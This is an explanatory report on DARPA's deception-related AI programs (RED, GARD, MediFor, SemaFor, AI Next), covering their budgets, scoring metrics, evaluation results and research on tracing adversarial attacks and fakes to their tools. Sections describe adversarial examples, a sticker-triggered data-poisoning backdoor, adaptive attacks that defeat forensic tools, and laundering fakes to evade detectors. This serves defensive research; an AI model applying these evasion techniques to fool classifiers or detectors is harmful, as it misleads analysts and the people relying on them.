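# DARPA's Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED) and its AI robustness programs: GARD, SemaFor, MediFor and AI Next

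## AI Next and the place of each program in it

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds risky, long-range research for the US Department of Defense. Between 2016 and the mid-2020s, it ran four efforts against deception. Two, Media Forensics (MediFor) and its successor Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), dealt with fakes that might fool people. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) dealt with attacks on machine-learning models. The small Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED) effort covered both, and its researchers tried to work out which tools an attacker had used. In 2018, DARPA announced AI Next, a funding campaign that included dozens of its new and existing AI programs.

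DARPA does most of its work through programs, each with a technical goal, a budget and an end date. The agency publishes a call for proposals and signs contracts with the companies, universities and laboratories it selects, which it calls performers. A program manager runs the effort and usually stays at the agency for only a few years. David Doermann, who led the work on manipulated images and video, finished a four-year appointment in July 2018, according to *Integrating Science with Service* (2018), a notice from UMIACS, his home institute at the University of Maryland. Programs often continue after their managers leave, and at least three of the four efforts here had more than one manager.

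### Models and people as targets

DARPA's *RED* page describes two targets of deception. Attackers can deceive a machine-learning model, either while it trains or once it is in use, and they can deceive people with false images, video, audio or text.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. An attacker could slightly change the pixels in a photograph of a tank so that the model classifies it as a truck, even though a person still sees a tank.

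Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that the model later misbehaves. For example, he might add to the training set some photographs of tanks with a small yellow sticker on the hull, all labeled "truck". The finished model then works normally except when it is shown a tank with that sticker, which it classifies as a truck.

Falsified media are images, video, audio or text that someone has manipulated or generated entirely. A simple example is a computer-generated portrait of a person who does not exist. DARPA's *SemaFor* mentions that such portraits may show mismatched earrings.

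A toolchain is the software, settings and sequence of steps that an attacker uses to make an attack or falsified media. Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020) relays DARPA's example of an intelligence analyst reviewing a video after attackers have changed the identity of a person in it. The toolchain in that case might be a face-swapping program, the settings its user chose, and a final compression step to hide the seams. An adversarial example also has a toolchain, which is why a single effort could address attacks against both models and people.

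### The AI Next campaign

Steven Walker, then DARPA's director, announced AI Next on 7 September 2018 at the close of an agency symposium in Maryland. DARPA (2018) said it would invest more than $2 billion over several years in "new and existing programs". The announcement focused on the general limits of existing AI more than on deception. DARPA divided the history of AI into waves. The first used rules that experts wrote by hand, as in tax-preparation software, and the second used statistical learning from large bodies of data. Second-wave systems need a lot of good data, adapt badly to new conditions and cannot explain their results. DARPA wanted a third wave that could reason about context, and Walker spoke of turning computers from specialized tools into "partners in problem-solving".

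The campaign had five areas, which DARPA set out in DARPA's *AI Next Campaign*, a page it has since marked complete:

- New capabilities meant putting AI to work in DARPA's other projects and automating slow Pentagon business, such as the accreditation of software before deployment.
- Robust AI dealt with the ways in which AI systems fail, which DARPA considered poorly understood.
- Adversarial AI dealt with enemies: changes to inputs that would fool a model but never a human, corrupted training data, and cyberattacks on the software itself.
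- High-performance AI covered faster and less power-hungry hardware, and learning from less labeled data.
- Next-generation AI covered systems that can explain their actions and reason with common sense.

GARD's work on defending models matches AI Next's adversarial area almost exactly. DARPA puts the detection of fakes in a different area, new capabilities, where it lists "detection of fraudulent imagery" among more than 60 existing programs that already used AI. That description fits MediFor, although the page names neither MediFor nor GARD.

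AI Next was a campaign made up of many programs, each with its own call for proposals, manager and budget line. The $2 billion was the total across all of them, and DARPA defined loosely which programs belonged. In its announcement, DARPA counted more than 20 programs that were advancing AI and more than 60 that were applying it. On its historical timeline, DARPA describes the campaign as a portfolio of "some 50 new and existing programs". Because these counts differ so much, it is hard to tell from the total alone whether a given program was included.

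MediFor predates AI Next. DARPA first posted the call for proposals, DARPA's *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), in September 2015, three years before Walker's announcement. A May 2017 budget paper, DARPA's *Information Analytics Technology*, shows $17.0 million for MediFor in fiscal year 2016, which began in October 2015. It also reports that researchers had collected images and videos for training and testing, and had designed ways of scoring the algorithms. The February 2018 edition gives $19.1 million for 2017 and $28.9 million for 2018, with a request for $23.0 million for 2019. DARPA had therefore budgeted about $65 million for MediFor by the end of fiscal year 2018, the year it launched AI Next. The 2019 request was lower because MediFor was moving from development to testing for future users.

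DARPA published the call for GARD, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), on 12 February 2019, after the launch of AI Next. In its budget request the following month, *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), DARPA traced GARD to technical problems that had come up in an earlier program, Lifelong Learning Machines, and did not mention media forensics. It put GARD's funding at $6.1 million for 2019 and requested $17.2 million for 2020.

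GARD and MediFor also drew on different accounts, GARD on basic research and MediFor on applied research. A third account, the "Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis" project in DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019), sounds closest to the campaign's theme. It grew from $69.2 million in 2018 to a requested $161.2 million in 2020. The money was for work such as explainable AI and software for following complex chains of events, and none of it was for GARD, MediFor or SemaFor.

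SemaFor followed in August 2019, when DARPA published *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*. It grew out of MediFor more than AI Next. In GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*, Matt Turek, who managed both MediFor and SemaFor, said that MediFor had "largely ended" and that SemaFor was its broader follow-on.

### RED as an AI Exploration project

Of the four programs, RED has the clearest documented link to AI Next, through a scheme for small projects called AI Exploration (AIE). DARPA opened AIE on 20 July 2018, as Intelligence Community News' *DARPA announces Artificial Intelligence Exploration program* reported, and renewed it in August 2019. It published later topics under a general announcement, DARPA-PA-19-03. The notice for RED, DARPA's *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020), is numbered DARPA-PA-19-03-09, which makes it the ninth opportunity in that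 series. DARPA called AIE "a key component of the campaign" both at the launch and on its campaign page.

AIE status meant a small, fast project. Researchers had 18 months from the award to establish whether an idea was feasible, and DARPA aimed to start work within three months of the announcement. Another AIE opportunity, *Artificial Intelligence Mitigations of Emergent Execution (AIMEE)*, followed this model for computer security. DARPA posted the call on 9 October 2019 and wanted proposals of at most eight pages by 8 November. It supplied a model agreement in advance and reserved the right to end negotiations if no contract was signed by 6 January 2020. An award could fund a nine-month feasibility study and then, at DARPA's option, a nine-month proof of concept. Each was limited to $500,000, for a total of $1 million, including any share of the cost paid by the performer.

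RED followed a similar schedule. DARPA issued the call on 1 July 2020, and Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that eight-page proposals were due by 30 July. If the agency kept to its three-month target, work began around the start of October 2020 and the 18 months ended in the spring of 2022.

RED's budget is less clear, since the public notice gives no ceiling on awards. AIMEE and DARPA's *Gamebreaker AIE Opportunity*, the fifth in the series, both had a ceiling of $1 million per award, so the same figure is a reasonable guess for RED. The whole effort could have cost more, because DARPA could choose several performers.

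SemaFor, a full program, differed in both timing and contract size. DARPA posted the SemaFor call on 23 August 2019 and signed a contract with the firm Systems & Technology Research nearly a year later, on 7 August 2020, according to DARPA's award notice, *HR001120C0129 Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2024). Another SemaFor contract, listed in HigherGov's *HR001120C0126*, had a potential value of about $11.2 million, as much as eleven AIMEE awards at the maximum, and an end date of December 2024.

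### How DARPA grouped the programs

The closest thing to an official classification of these programs is in *AI* (Scherlis, 2020), the slides for a March 2020 talk by William Scherlis. He directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which housed MediFor, SemaFor and GARD. Scherlis sorted the office's work into four themes and put MediFor, labeled "deep fakes", and SemaFor, labeled "false narratives", under "Confidence in the information domain". He did not list GARD there.

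GARD appears later, on a slide about testing AI systems before and during use. Under the aim of designing robust and resilient AI models, Scherlis listed GARD, MediFor, SemaFor and Explainable AI, DARPA's program on models that produce explanations of their outputs. He did not explain why he included MediFor and SemaFor, which detect faked media. One likely reason is that fake-detectors are often machine-learning models themselves, and forgers have a strong incentive to fool them. MediFor and SemaFor also appear on a third slide, about applying AI to military missions, but GARD does not.

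These slides are good evidence that DARPA saw the media programs and GARD as related well before RED began, but weak evidence of a common plan. The themes belonged to one office, the slides do not use the name AI Next, and RED did not yet exist. Neither AI Next's launch announcement nor its later web page mentions MediFor, SemaFor, GARD or RED, and no known DARPA document presents the four as a single planned portfolio.

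The firmest link between the programs was their managers. Turek led MediFor after Doermann, as GovCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI* shows, and in August 2019 he presented SemaFor to prospective bidders with slides that DARPA (2019) published. He was also RED's manager when it opened, so RED began under the person who knew the media programs best. Hava Siegelmann introduced GARD, the program that defended models, in February 2019. She told the press, in The Sociable's *‘We paid little attention to vulnerabilities in machine learning platforms’*, that the field had "rushed ahead" without attending to how easily others could corrupt or deceive its systems. Bruce Draper later took over GARD, and by May 2022 he was also leading RED, according to DOT&E's *RED* (2022), a project summary from the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

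| Effort | Dates | Program managers | Funding by fiscal year | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediFor | Call in September 2015; funded from fiscal 2016; still on DARPA's list in March 2020 | David Doermann until July 2018, then Matt Turek | 2016: $17.0 million; 2017: $19.1 million; 2018: $28.9 million; 2019: $23.0 million requested | Can an analyst trust this image or video? |
| GARD | Call in February 2019 | Hava Siegelmann, then Bruce Draper | 2019: $6.1 million; 2020: $17.2 million requested | How can a model keep working when someone tries to deceive it? |
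| SemaFor | Call in August 2019; one contract dates from August 2020 and another ran to December 2024 | Matt Turek at launch | One contract of about $11.2 million, which is not the program's total | Is this item false, where does it really come from, and did its maker mean harm? |
| RED | Call in July 2020; 18 months under AIE rules | Matt Turek at launch, Bruce Draper by May 2022 | No figure in the public notice | Which tools produced this attack? |

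## Defending models and detecting fakes: GARD, MediFor and SemaFor

When DARPA called for GARD proposals in February 2019, researchers had published dozens of attacks on machine-learning models and defenses against them. DARPA described the field as increasingly pessimistic because new attacks kept defeating the defenses. The most promising defense was adversarial training, in which developers alter the training inputs as an attacker would and teach the model to classify them correctly. This protects a model against any attack that keeps its changes within a set size. But the training is slow and protects only against the kind of change the developers planned for. A model trained to ignore faint noise across a whole image may still fail when someone puts a bright sticker in one corner.

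### GARD's attackers and limits

GARD had three objectives: to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, to build defenses that work against broad classes of attack, and to create realistic test scenarios that show which defense suits which situation. The work was to take four years. DARPA barred any organization that built defenses from also building the testbed, so that no team would evaluate its own defenses.

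The scenarios varied in how much the attacker knew. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A blind attacker knows little about the model and cannot query it, but might develop an attack on a different model and hope it also works on the target. Researchers had rarely studied blind attacks, but DARPA wanted them covered because keeping a model secret does not stop them. Each phase also needed at least one test in the physical world. An attacker who puts stickers on a street sign gets past any defense that only guards against tampering with the digital image.

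DARPA let teams use attacks published before or during the program, but not invent new ones. A good score therefore meant that a defense had survived known attacks. It was weaker evidence that the defense would withstand an enemy who studied it and designed an attack against it, which is how earlier defenses had failed.

DARPA also excluded methods that only detect attacks. Detection could be part of a defense, but DARPA did not consider it a full solution. A self-driving car that detects tampering with a sign still has to work out whether the sign means "stop". Theft of training data, ordinary cybersecurity and attacks on actual military systems were out of scope too.

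### How GARD scored a defense

GARD's two main scores use four measurements of accuracy:

- N is the model's accuracy without an attack.
- P is its accuracy under attack with no defense.
- B is its accuracy under attack with an existing baseline defense.
- M is its accuracy under attack with the new defense.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers:

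DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the new defense's gain with the baseline's:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a model classifies 90% of images correctly and an attack cuts this to 10%. The baseline defense brings it back to 40% and the new defense to 74%. The DFOM is then 64/80, or 0.80, and the DIBD is 64/30, or about 2.13. DARPA set these goals:

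| Phase | Images: DFOM / DIBD | Sound and video: DFOM / DIBD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (12 months) | above 0.3 / above 1.3 | above 0.3 / above 1.3 |
| 2 (18 months) | above 0.7 / above 2 | above 0.7 / above 10 |
| 3 (18 months) | above 0.95 / above 3 | above 0.95 / above 100 |

The defense in the example meets both image goals for Phase 2 and neither for Phase 3. No defense could pass Phase 3 in this example, because even one that restored accuracy to the full 90% would have a DIBD of only 80/30, or 2.67.

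This is because DIBD equals the new defense's DFOM divided by the baseline's. The baseline in the example recovers 37.5% of the lost accuracy, so the highest possible DIBD is 1/0.375, or about 2.67. A DIBD above 3 is possible only if the baseline recovers less than a third of the loss, which here means an accuracy below about 36.7%. The Phase 3 goal for sound and video requires a baseline that recovers less than 1%. DARPA probably expected the existing defenses for sound and video to be almost useless. It noted in its call that there was little research on attacks against audio and that no defenses against physical audio attacks had appeared. Still, a goal defined this way gets harder to reach whenever the baseline defense improves.

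The two scores also don't measure how a defense affects accuracy on ordinary inputs, though adversarial training often lowers that accuracy. DARPA did plan to consider other measures, such as computing and energy use, when judging whether a team had met its goals.

DARPA's *GARD* page lists the software and data the teams released but gives no DFOM or DIBD scores, so it does not show whether any team met the goals for any phase.

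### MediFor's integrity score

According to DARPA's *media forensics* page, manipulators had the advantage when the MediFor teams started work. Existing forensic tools checked only some aspects of an image, did not scale to large collections, and were not part of any system that could automate a complete analysis.

MediFor's researchers looked for three kinds of evidence. Digital integrity concerns the file and its pixels, such as whether one patch of an image has different noise from the rest. Physical integrity concerns the laws of physics, such as whether all the shadows are consistent with the same position of the sun. Semantic integrity concerns whether the content fits other known facts. GovCIO Media described one project in which researchers trained a network to estimate the weather from pixels alone, using accurate weather data to correct it. An analyst could use such a network to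 question a photo of a sunny street if records show that it rained there that day.

Each detector produced a numerical integrity score. Fusion algorithms combined the scores into a single number for the whole image or video, and analysts could start with the items that scored lowest. In GovCIO Media's report, Matt Turek, MediFor's manager, compared such tools to spam filters. Combining the scores was meant to catch forgers who might hide the digital traces of an edit but would struggle to get the physics and the facts right as well.

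### What NIST found

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, tested media forensics systems for DARPA every year from 2017 to 2020. The 2018 round drew 25 teams from universities and companies, as Lee, Yates and colleagues (2020), in *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)*, reported. It had five main tasks:

- decide whether an image or video had been manipulated, and find where;
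- decide whether part of one image had been pasted into another;
- decide whether an image came from a claimed event;
- find images related to a given one in a collection of about a million;
- reconstruct the sequence of edits that connected them.

Two extra challenges covered matching media to the camera that captured it and detecting media made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading AI image generators.

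To score the answers, NIST needed to know exactly what the editors had done. A contractor, PAR Government Systems, worked with NIST on software that recorded each editing step and the area it affected. People made about 30% of the manipulated test material by hand in programs such as Photoshop. Software extended existing edits to make another 31% and generated the remaining 39% from scratch.

NIST's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen manipulated image as more likely to be manipulated than a randomly chosen original. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system would get 1. The best of the 17 teams that looked for manipulated images had an AUC of 0.83, and more than half had 0.61 or less. The best system caught 47% of the manipulated images when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the originals.

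That is too weak to determine whether an image is fake. If an analyst ran the system on 100,000 images, 100 of them fake, it would flag 47 of the fakes and about 5,000 genuine images. Only about 1% of the flagged images would be fake, but this is still about ten times the share in the whole collection, so the score helps the analyst decide which images to examine first.

Finding the altered region was harder. On a scale where 0 means no relation to the true region and 1 means a perfect match, the best team scored 0.26. For video, the best AUC was 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Teams did much better at finding images related to a given image. The best system found 90% of them within its first 300 results but was less successful at working out the order of the edits.

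The best result on GAN images was an AUC of 0.79, but Lee and colleagues advised caution. Many of those images also contained ordinary edits, so a system could have flagged them without detecting the GAN-generated content.

Fiscus, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview*, presented the final round. The table compares it with 2018.

| Task | Best AUC, 2018 | Caught at 5% false alarms, 2018 | Best AUC, 2020 | Caught at 5% false alarms, 2020 |
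|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated images | 0.83 | 47% | 0.81 | 44%, for one of two nearly tied systems |
| Manipulated video, content only | 0.59 | 12% | 0.92 | 27% |
| Manipulated video, with metadata | not in the 2018 summary | not in the 2018 summary | 0.99 | 94% |

NIST used new test material each year, and the later images may have been harder, so the flat result for images does not prove that the detectors failed to improve. The gain on video is probably too large to be explained by new material alone, but much of the best performance depended on metadata, the technical information stored with the video. This metadata may be lost when someone re-saves the file or uploads it to a social network.

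The 2020 systems could also skip images they were not suited to. For example, a tool that checks the lighting on faces has to skip an image with no face. The best system that did this had an AUC of 0.86 but scored only 63% of the images. Each detector works on only some of the material, which is a good reason to combine many of them.

### SemaFor and the NewsWire story

Many of MediFor's detectors relied on statistical fingerprints, the regular traces a camera or an editing program leaves in a file. DARPA argued that forgers could often fool such detectors with a little more data, computing power or programming. One of NIST's 2020 experiments supports this. Fiscus and colleagues compared how detectors performed on blurred images and on blurred images whose makers had also tampered with the camera's noise pattern. The detectors generally did worse on the second set, and worse again when the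 makers had also disguised the camera model.

SemaFor's researchers therefore concentrated on errors of meaning. DARPA reasoned that generators learn patterns from data without understanding what they depict, so they make mistakes that a person would not. A forger would have to get every detail right, because a defender would need to find only one or a few mistakes to detect the fake.

DARPA explained SemaFor's three tasks to bidders with an invented news story. It carries the byline Bob Smith, the date 1 April 2019 and the name of a news organization, NewsWire. The text describes a "vast, violent group" protesting against Social Security cuts outside the US Capitol on a rainy spring day. The story also includes an image, a video and an audio recording in which a speaker welcomes the crowd on "this beautiful spring day" and people cheer.

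Detection means comparing these pieces to judge whether the story is false. All of them fit the word "protest", but the image, video and audio do not fit "violent group". The speaker also calls the day beautiful, which is inconsistent with the rain in the text.

Source attribution means judging whether the story really comes from NewsWire and Bob Smith. In DARPA's example, Smith is a technology reporter who does not cover social events. The vocabulary is unlike his, and NewsWire uses images differently in its articles. A system with good models of both would conclude that the claimed source is wrong. (RED's task, toolchain attribution, was to identify the tools behind a fake.)

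Characterization means judging whether someone falsified the story with malicious intent, which DARPA defined as intent to cause a negative reaction in the real world. In this example, the evidence is the number of contradictions, the unsupported word "violent" and the false use of a trusted organization's name.

This evidence is suggestive at best. A technology reporter filling in for a colleague might write about an unfamiliar subject in an unfamiliar style, and might get the weather wrong. Characterization is especially prone to error in such cases because it relies on the results of the other two tasks. DARPA saw part of the problem and asked bidders how their systems would recognize a contradiction that existed only because the software had misinterpreted an image or recording.

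### SemaFor's goals and results

In the first phase, SemaFor's detectors were to catch 80% of falsified items with a 10% false alarm rate. By the third phase, they were to catch 90% with a 5% false alarm rate. The goals for source attribution were the same. Systems also had to rank items by how malicious they were, with accuracy rising from 70% to 85%.

The first detection goal only matched what DARPA described as the existing standard for images. The task was hard because the material combined text, images, audio and video, and grew from single news articles to collections of articles about the same event. In answers to bidders' questions, DARPA (2019) said the objectives would not change when the teams moved on to collections.

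The fullest account of the results comes from Aptima, the company that ran SemaFor's evaluations. Cassani, Davinroy and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Synthetic Media Detection in Training and Operations*, summarized 111 evaluation tasks. Detectors did very well on AI-generated images and consistently well on synthetic audio. They caught only 47% of images with part of another picture pasted in. They caught an average of 71% of deepfake videos and did worse on those from newer generators.

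Those two figures are well below 90%, but Cassani and colleagues did not give the corresponding false alarm rates, so the amount by which SemaFor missed its goals cannot be calculated from them. A detector can always catch more fakes if its users accept more false alarms. Cassani and colleagues also use "attribution" more broadly than DARPA's original task did, to include identifying the AI model that made an item.

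Systems could handle simple characterization tasks, such as choosing between two categories of intended audience. They did poorly when they had to infer intent or recognize that someone had put material in a misleading new context. The hardest tasks required them to compare different types of media. This is a serious weakness for SemaFor, because the NewsWire story is a task of this kind.

In a study with more than 300 participants, the detectors outperformed people on most tasks. Participants judged manipulated images correctly about two-thirds of the time and AI-written text 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

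Cassani and colleagues also tried early versions of the tools with military, police and newsroom users. An early design confused users by combining the detectors' results into one confidence score, much as MediFor had, especially when the detectors disagreed. Users preferred to see each result separately, with an explanation, even if the results conflicted. They also cared more about explanations than about accuracy or speed.

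### Do generators still make semantic errors?

DARPA's argument for SemaFor depends on generators making semantic errors and defenders being able to find them. Recent research provides more evidence about the detectors than about the errors.

*SynthForensics* (2026) is a test set of videos of people generated entirely by five text-to-video AI models. Leading detectors failed on it. Detectors trained on these videos did well on others of the same kind but badly on older deepfakes, which were made by altering real footage. The result suggests that these detectors still learn the traces of particular production methods, the weakness SemaFor was supposed to overcome. A detector based on errors of meaning should depend less on how a video was made.

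Audio has a similar problem. In *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*, Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025) write that detectors have significant difficulty with fake recordings that have been processed or "laundered", meaning treated to hide their origin. SemaFor's audio detectors, otherwise among its most reliable, also did worse on laundered recordings. At the human rights organization WITNESS, anlen and Wojciak found that detection tools still underperform in practical use, partly because they do not fit the local context or explain their results.

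None of this work measures how many semantic errors current generators make, so it cannot settle whether DARPA's premise still holds. Obvious visual errors, such as mismatched earrings, have probably become less common as generators have improved. But improving a generator does not supply it with facts such as whether it rained in Washington on a given day or which subjects Bob Smith covers. A forger who makes the text, audio and images from one description can keep them consistent with each other and still get the facts wrong. Detecting these errors would require reliable outside information, and DARPA listed obtaining and using it among SemaFor's technical challenges.

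Defenders who treat a single mistake as enough to identify a fake will also flag some genuine news, because genuine news contains mistakes too and every detector sometimes raises a false alarm. If ten independent detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine items, about 40% of genuine items will set off at least one. Defenders can reduce false alarms by requiring several detectors to agree, but the forger then no longer has to get every detail right.

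## Tracing an attack to its tools: RED

In its July 2020 call for RED, DARPA asked researchers to work backward from an attack to its toolchain. Detectors can flag a fake video, and defenses can keep a model working under attack, but neither shows how the attacker did it.

In the first of RED's two phases, performers were to write algorithms that identify the toolchain behind an attack. In the second, they were to develop scalable databases of toolchains so that investigators could compare a new attack with earlier ones. Route Fifty reported that each toolchain would need a signature that a computer could store and search.

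Military & Aerospace Electronics also listed DARPA's long-term goals. The methods should need little or no prior knowledge of the tools and only a few examples of each. They should sort attacks into families automatically, work for both attacks on models and falsified media, and handle the volume of material on the internet. Meeting all of these goals was far too much for an 18-month project. DARPA instead asked for approaches that would generalize broadly and a roadmap toward a system that could meet many of the goals.

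### One altered video, four programs

DARPA's example of the analyst's altered video helps distinguish RED's task from the other programs' tasks. Suppose again that the attackers used a face-swapping program and then compressed the file, and that the video is presented as coming from a news organization.

| Program | What it could tell the analyst |
|---|---|
| GARD | Nothing about the face swap. If the attackers had also added faint noise to fool the analyst's face-recognition model, a GARD defense would help the model give the answer it would have given without the noise. |
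| MediFor | A low integrity score, perhaps because the noise around the face differs from the noise in the rest of the frame. |
| SemaFor | Whether the video is false, whether it really comes from the news organization, and whether its maker meant harm. |
| RED | Which family of face-swapping program the attackers probably used, with which settings, and that they compressed the result afterward. |

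The tasks overlap in practice. MediFor's teams had already tried to reconstruct sequences of edits, though by comparing related images in a large collection. SemaFor's evaluators later counted identifying the AI model used to make an item as a form of attribution, which is close to RED's task.

SemaFor's original source attribution starts from a claim, such as a byline or a logo, while toolchain attribution needs no claim and starts from traces in the file. An analyst can learn that a video did not come from the news organization whose logo it carries without learning which program made it, and can identify the program without learning whether someone at the organization used it.

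### Why a tool does not identify its user

DARPA hoped that toolchains would give clues to an attacker's identity, goals and skill. An attacker who had slightly modified a public tool would have at least the skill to make those changes. An attacker whose tools resembled no earlier ones might be highly skilled and well funded.

These inferences are weak on their own. In *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, a 2021 study from the research nonprofit MITRE, Dotter, Xie and colleagues pointed out that anyone can download and modify many attack tools, and even the models used to develop attacks. They also cited the security researchers Guitton and Korzak, who argued that a cyberattack's sophistication does not necessarily indicate who carried it out. A skilled group may choose a tool because it is common, or imitate a rival's methods to shift the blame.

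Finding a known tool is stronger evidence of who made an attack when few other attackers use that tool. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain group made an attack, and knows that the group uses a certain tool in 80% of its attacks. If other attackers use the tool 40% of the time, finding it raises the probability only to about 18%. If they use it 1% of the time, the probability rises to about 90%. Identifying a private tool can therefore be strong evidence, but only until the tool leaks or someone copies it. Investigators would normally combine it with other evidence, such as the attacker's infrastructure and apparent intent.

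### Inferring the attack method and its settings

The researchers who took up DARPA's problem worked mainly on adversarial images. Many attacks on image classifiers use the model's gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by one fixed step in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats such steps and keeps each pixel's total change within a set limit. For these attacks, the toolchain consists of the attack method, the size and number of its steps, and the model whose gradient the attacker used.

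Dotter and colleagues generated attacks with three methods on three image classifiers and trained another network to tell the attacks apart. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the network identified the attack method in 50% to 78% of cases, where guessing would score 33%, and the classifier the attack was generated on in 50% to 83%. It did better on handwritten digits. The attacks' settings were harder to recover, and for DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest change that will fool a model, the results on photographs were no better than guessing. Dotter and colleagues could not rule out that their network had partly learned to recognize the size of the changes rather than a subtler signature.

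Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, borrowed two techniques from image forensics:

1. They attacked photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, with FGSM and PGD. The target was one of two common classifiers, ResNet50 or VGG16.
2. They processed each image to bring out the traces of the attack. A Laplacian filter adds up a pixel's eight neighbors and subtracts eight times the pixel itself. The result, called a residual, is near zero in smooth areas and large where a pixel stands out. Alternatively, a co-occurrence matrix counts how often a pixel of brightness i sits next to one of brightness j. Neighboring pixels in an ordinary photograph are usually similar, so most counts lie near the matrix's diagonal. The attack's noise spreads them out.
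3. They trained a network to sort the results into 13 classes: untouched images and 12 combinations of attack method, settings and target.
4. They added up the network's outputs to answer broader questions. For example, the total for all PGD classes gives the score for PGD.
5. They estimated the settings with a weighted average. If the network gives a weight of 0.6 to step size 1 and 0.2 to step size 3, the estimate is (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 3) / 0.8, or 1.5.

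The network distinguished untouched, FGSM and PGD images with 98% accuracy when given co-occurrence matrices. On the full set of 13 classes it reached 84%, while a network given the unprocessed images reached 93%. The errors were concentrated in the faintest attacks. For example, the co-occurrence network wrongly attributed 75% of the weakest FGSM attacks on VGG16 to ResNet50.

The estimates of the attacks' settings were mixed. The test attacks used PGD with 8, 12 or 16 steps, and the best method had a typical error of 3.42 steps. If the three values were equally common, always guessing 12 would have given a typical error of about 3.27, so the method recovered nothing useful about the number of steps. It did better on step size. Because each estimate is a weighted average of values from the training examples, it also cannot fall outside their range, so the estimate for an attack with 100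 steps would be at most 16.

Both teams cited the RED call, but that does not show that DARPA paid for their work. In the next two studies, researchers from Michigan State University, Northeastern University and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab acknowledged support from the RED program.

### Recovering the changes to an image

An investigator usually has only the attacked image, in which the original picture hides most of the changes the attacker made, called the perturbation. To estimate the perturbation, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, trained a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, on pairs of attacked and original ImageNet photographs. Subtracting the cleaned image from the attacked one gives the estimate.

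An ordinary denoiser did this badly. Its images were close to the originals, pixel by pixel, but the attacked classifiers gave only 43% of them the same label as the original. A perturbation is so finely tuned that a small remnant of it can still fool a model.

Gong and colleagues therefore made the denoiser class-aware by adding two requirements to its training. A known classifier had to treat the cleaned image like the original. It also had to make the same mistake when they added the estimated perturbation to the original image as it made on the real attack. They cropped and mixed the training images too, which helped the denoiser handle new ones. The final version had a larger pixel error than the ordinary denoiser but did much better on labels:

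| Attack | Cleaned image gets the original's label | Estimated perturbation causes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Methods used in training | 86% | 80% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks | 95% | 88% |
| Feature Attack, which can evade detectors | 93% | 63% |
| Adaptive attack, by someone who knows the denoiser | 36% | 57% |

The ordinary denoiser scored 85% on both measures, so the AutoAttack result is less impressive than it looks. The adaptive attack matters more for DARPA's purpose because an attacker who obtains the forensic tool can design an attack that defeats it, as happened with earlier defenses.

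A recovered perturbation is evidence about the toolchain that produced it but does not identify that toolchain. Gong and colleagues proposed comparing a new attack's effects with those of known attacks and inferring the new attack's properties from the closest match. This would need a library of known attacks, which is roughly what DARPA wanted from Phase 2.

### Inferring which model the attacker used

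Some attackers, like the blind attackers in GARD's scenarios, develop an attack on a substitute model, which becomes part of their toolchain. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023), Yao, Liu and colleagues tried to work out the substitute's design.

They trained 135 image classifiers, one for each combination of five architectures, three filter sizes, three activation functions (the formulas that set each artificial neuron's output) and three levels of pruning (the share of weights removed). They attacked these models with seven methods and trained a small network to infer the design from the attacks. The table gives the network's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one architecture, where guessing would score about 33%.

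| Attack | From the attacked image | From an estimated perturbation | From the true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| PGD | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 35% | 64% | 97% |
| Square | 39% | 44% | 44% |

The last column is an upper limit, since an investigator rarely has the original image needed to calculate the true perturbation. The middle column is more realistic. For it, Yao and colleagues estimated the perturbation with a denoiser like Gong's. The Carlini-Wagner attack makes very small changes, and much of the evidence is lost in the estimate. The Square attack tries random changes and keeps those that work. It never uses the model's gradient, so even the true perturbation contains little information about the model.

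These results came from networks tested on the same type of attack they had trained on. Accuracy generally fell when Yao and colleagues tested a network on a different type, except among closely related methods such as FGSM and PGD. Training on several types together helped, but not with Square.

They also found that attacks which transfer easily between models are hard to trace. Models with similar gradients are vulnerable to the same attacks, and those attacks contain little that could distinguish the models. The attacks that work best against an unknown target may therefore be the hardest to trace.

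Tracing a substitute model can still help a defender. When Yao and colleagues made the target differ from the attacker's substitute in all three details, the target's accuracy on transferred attacks rose from 0% to 66%, with no loss on ordinary images.

### Tracing fakes to generators

For falsified media, the counterpart of the attacker's model is the generator that made the image. *Reverse Engineering of Generative Models* (Asnani, Yin and colleagues, 2021) introduced "model parsing", which Yao's team later applied to adversarial examples. Model parsing aims to use a generator's images to infer its network architecture and the loss functions (formulas that measure its errors) its developers used in training.

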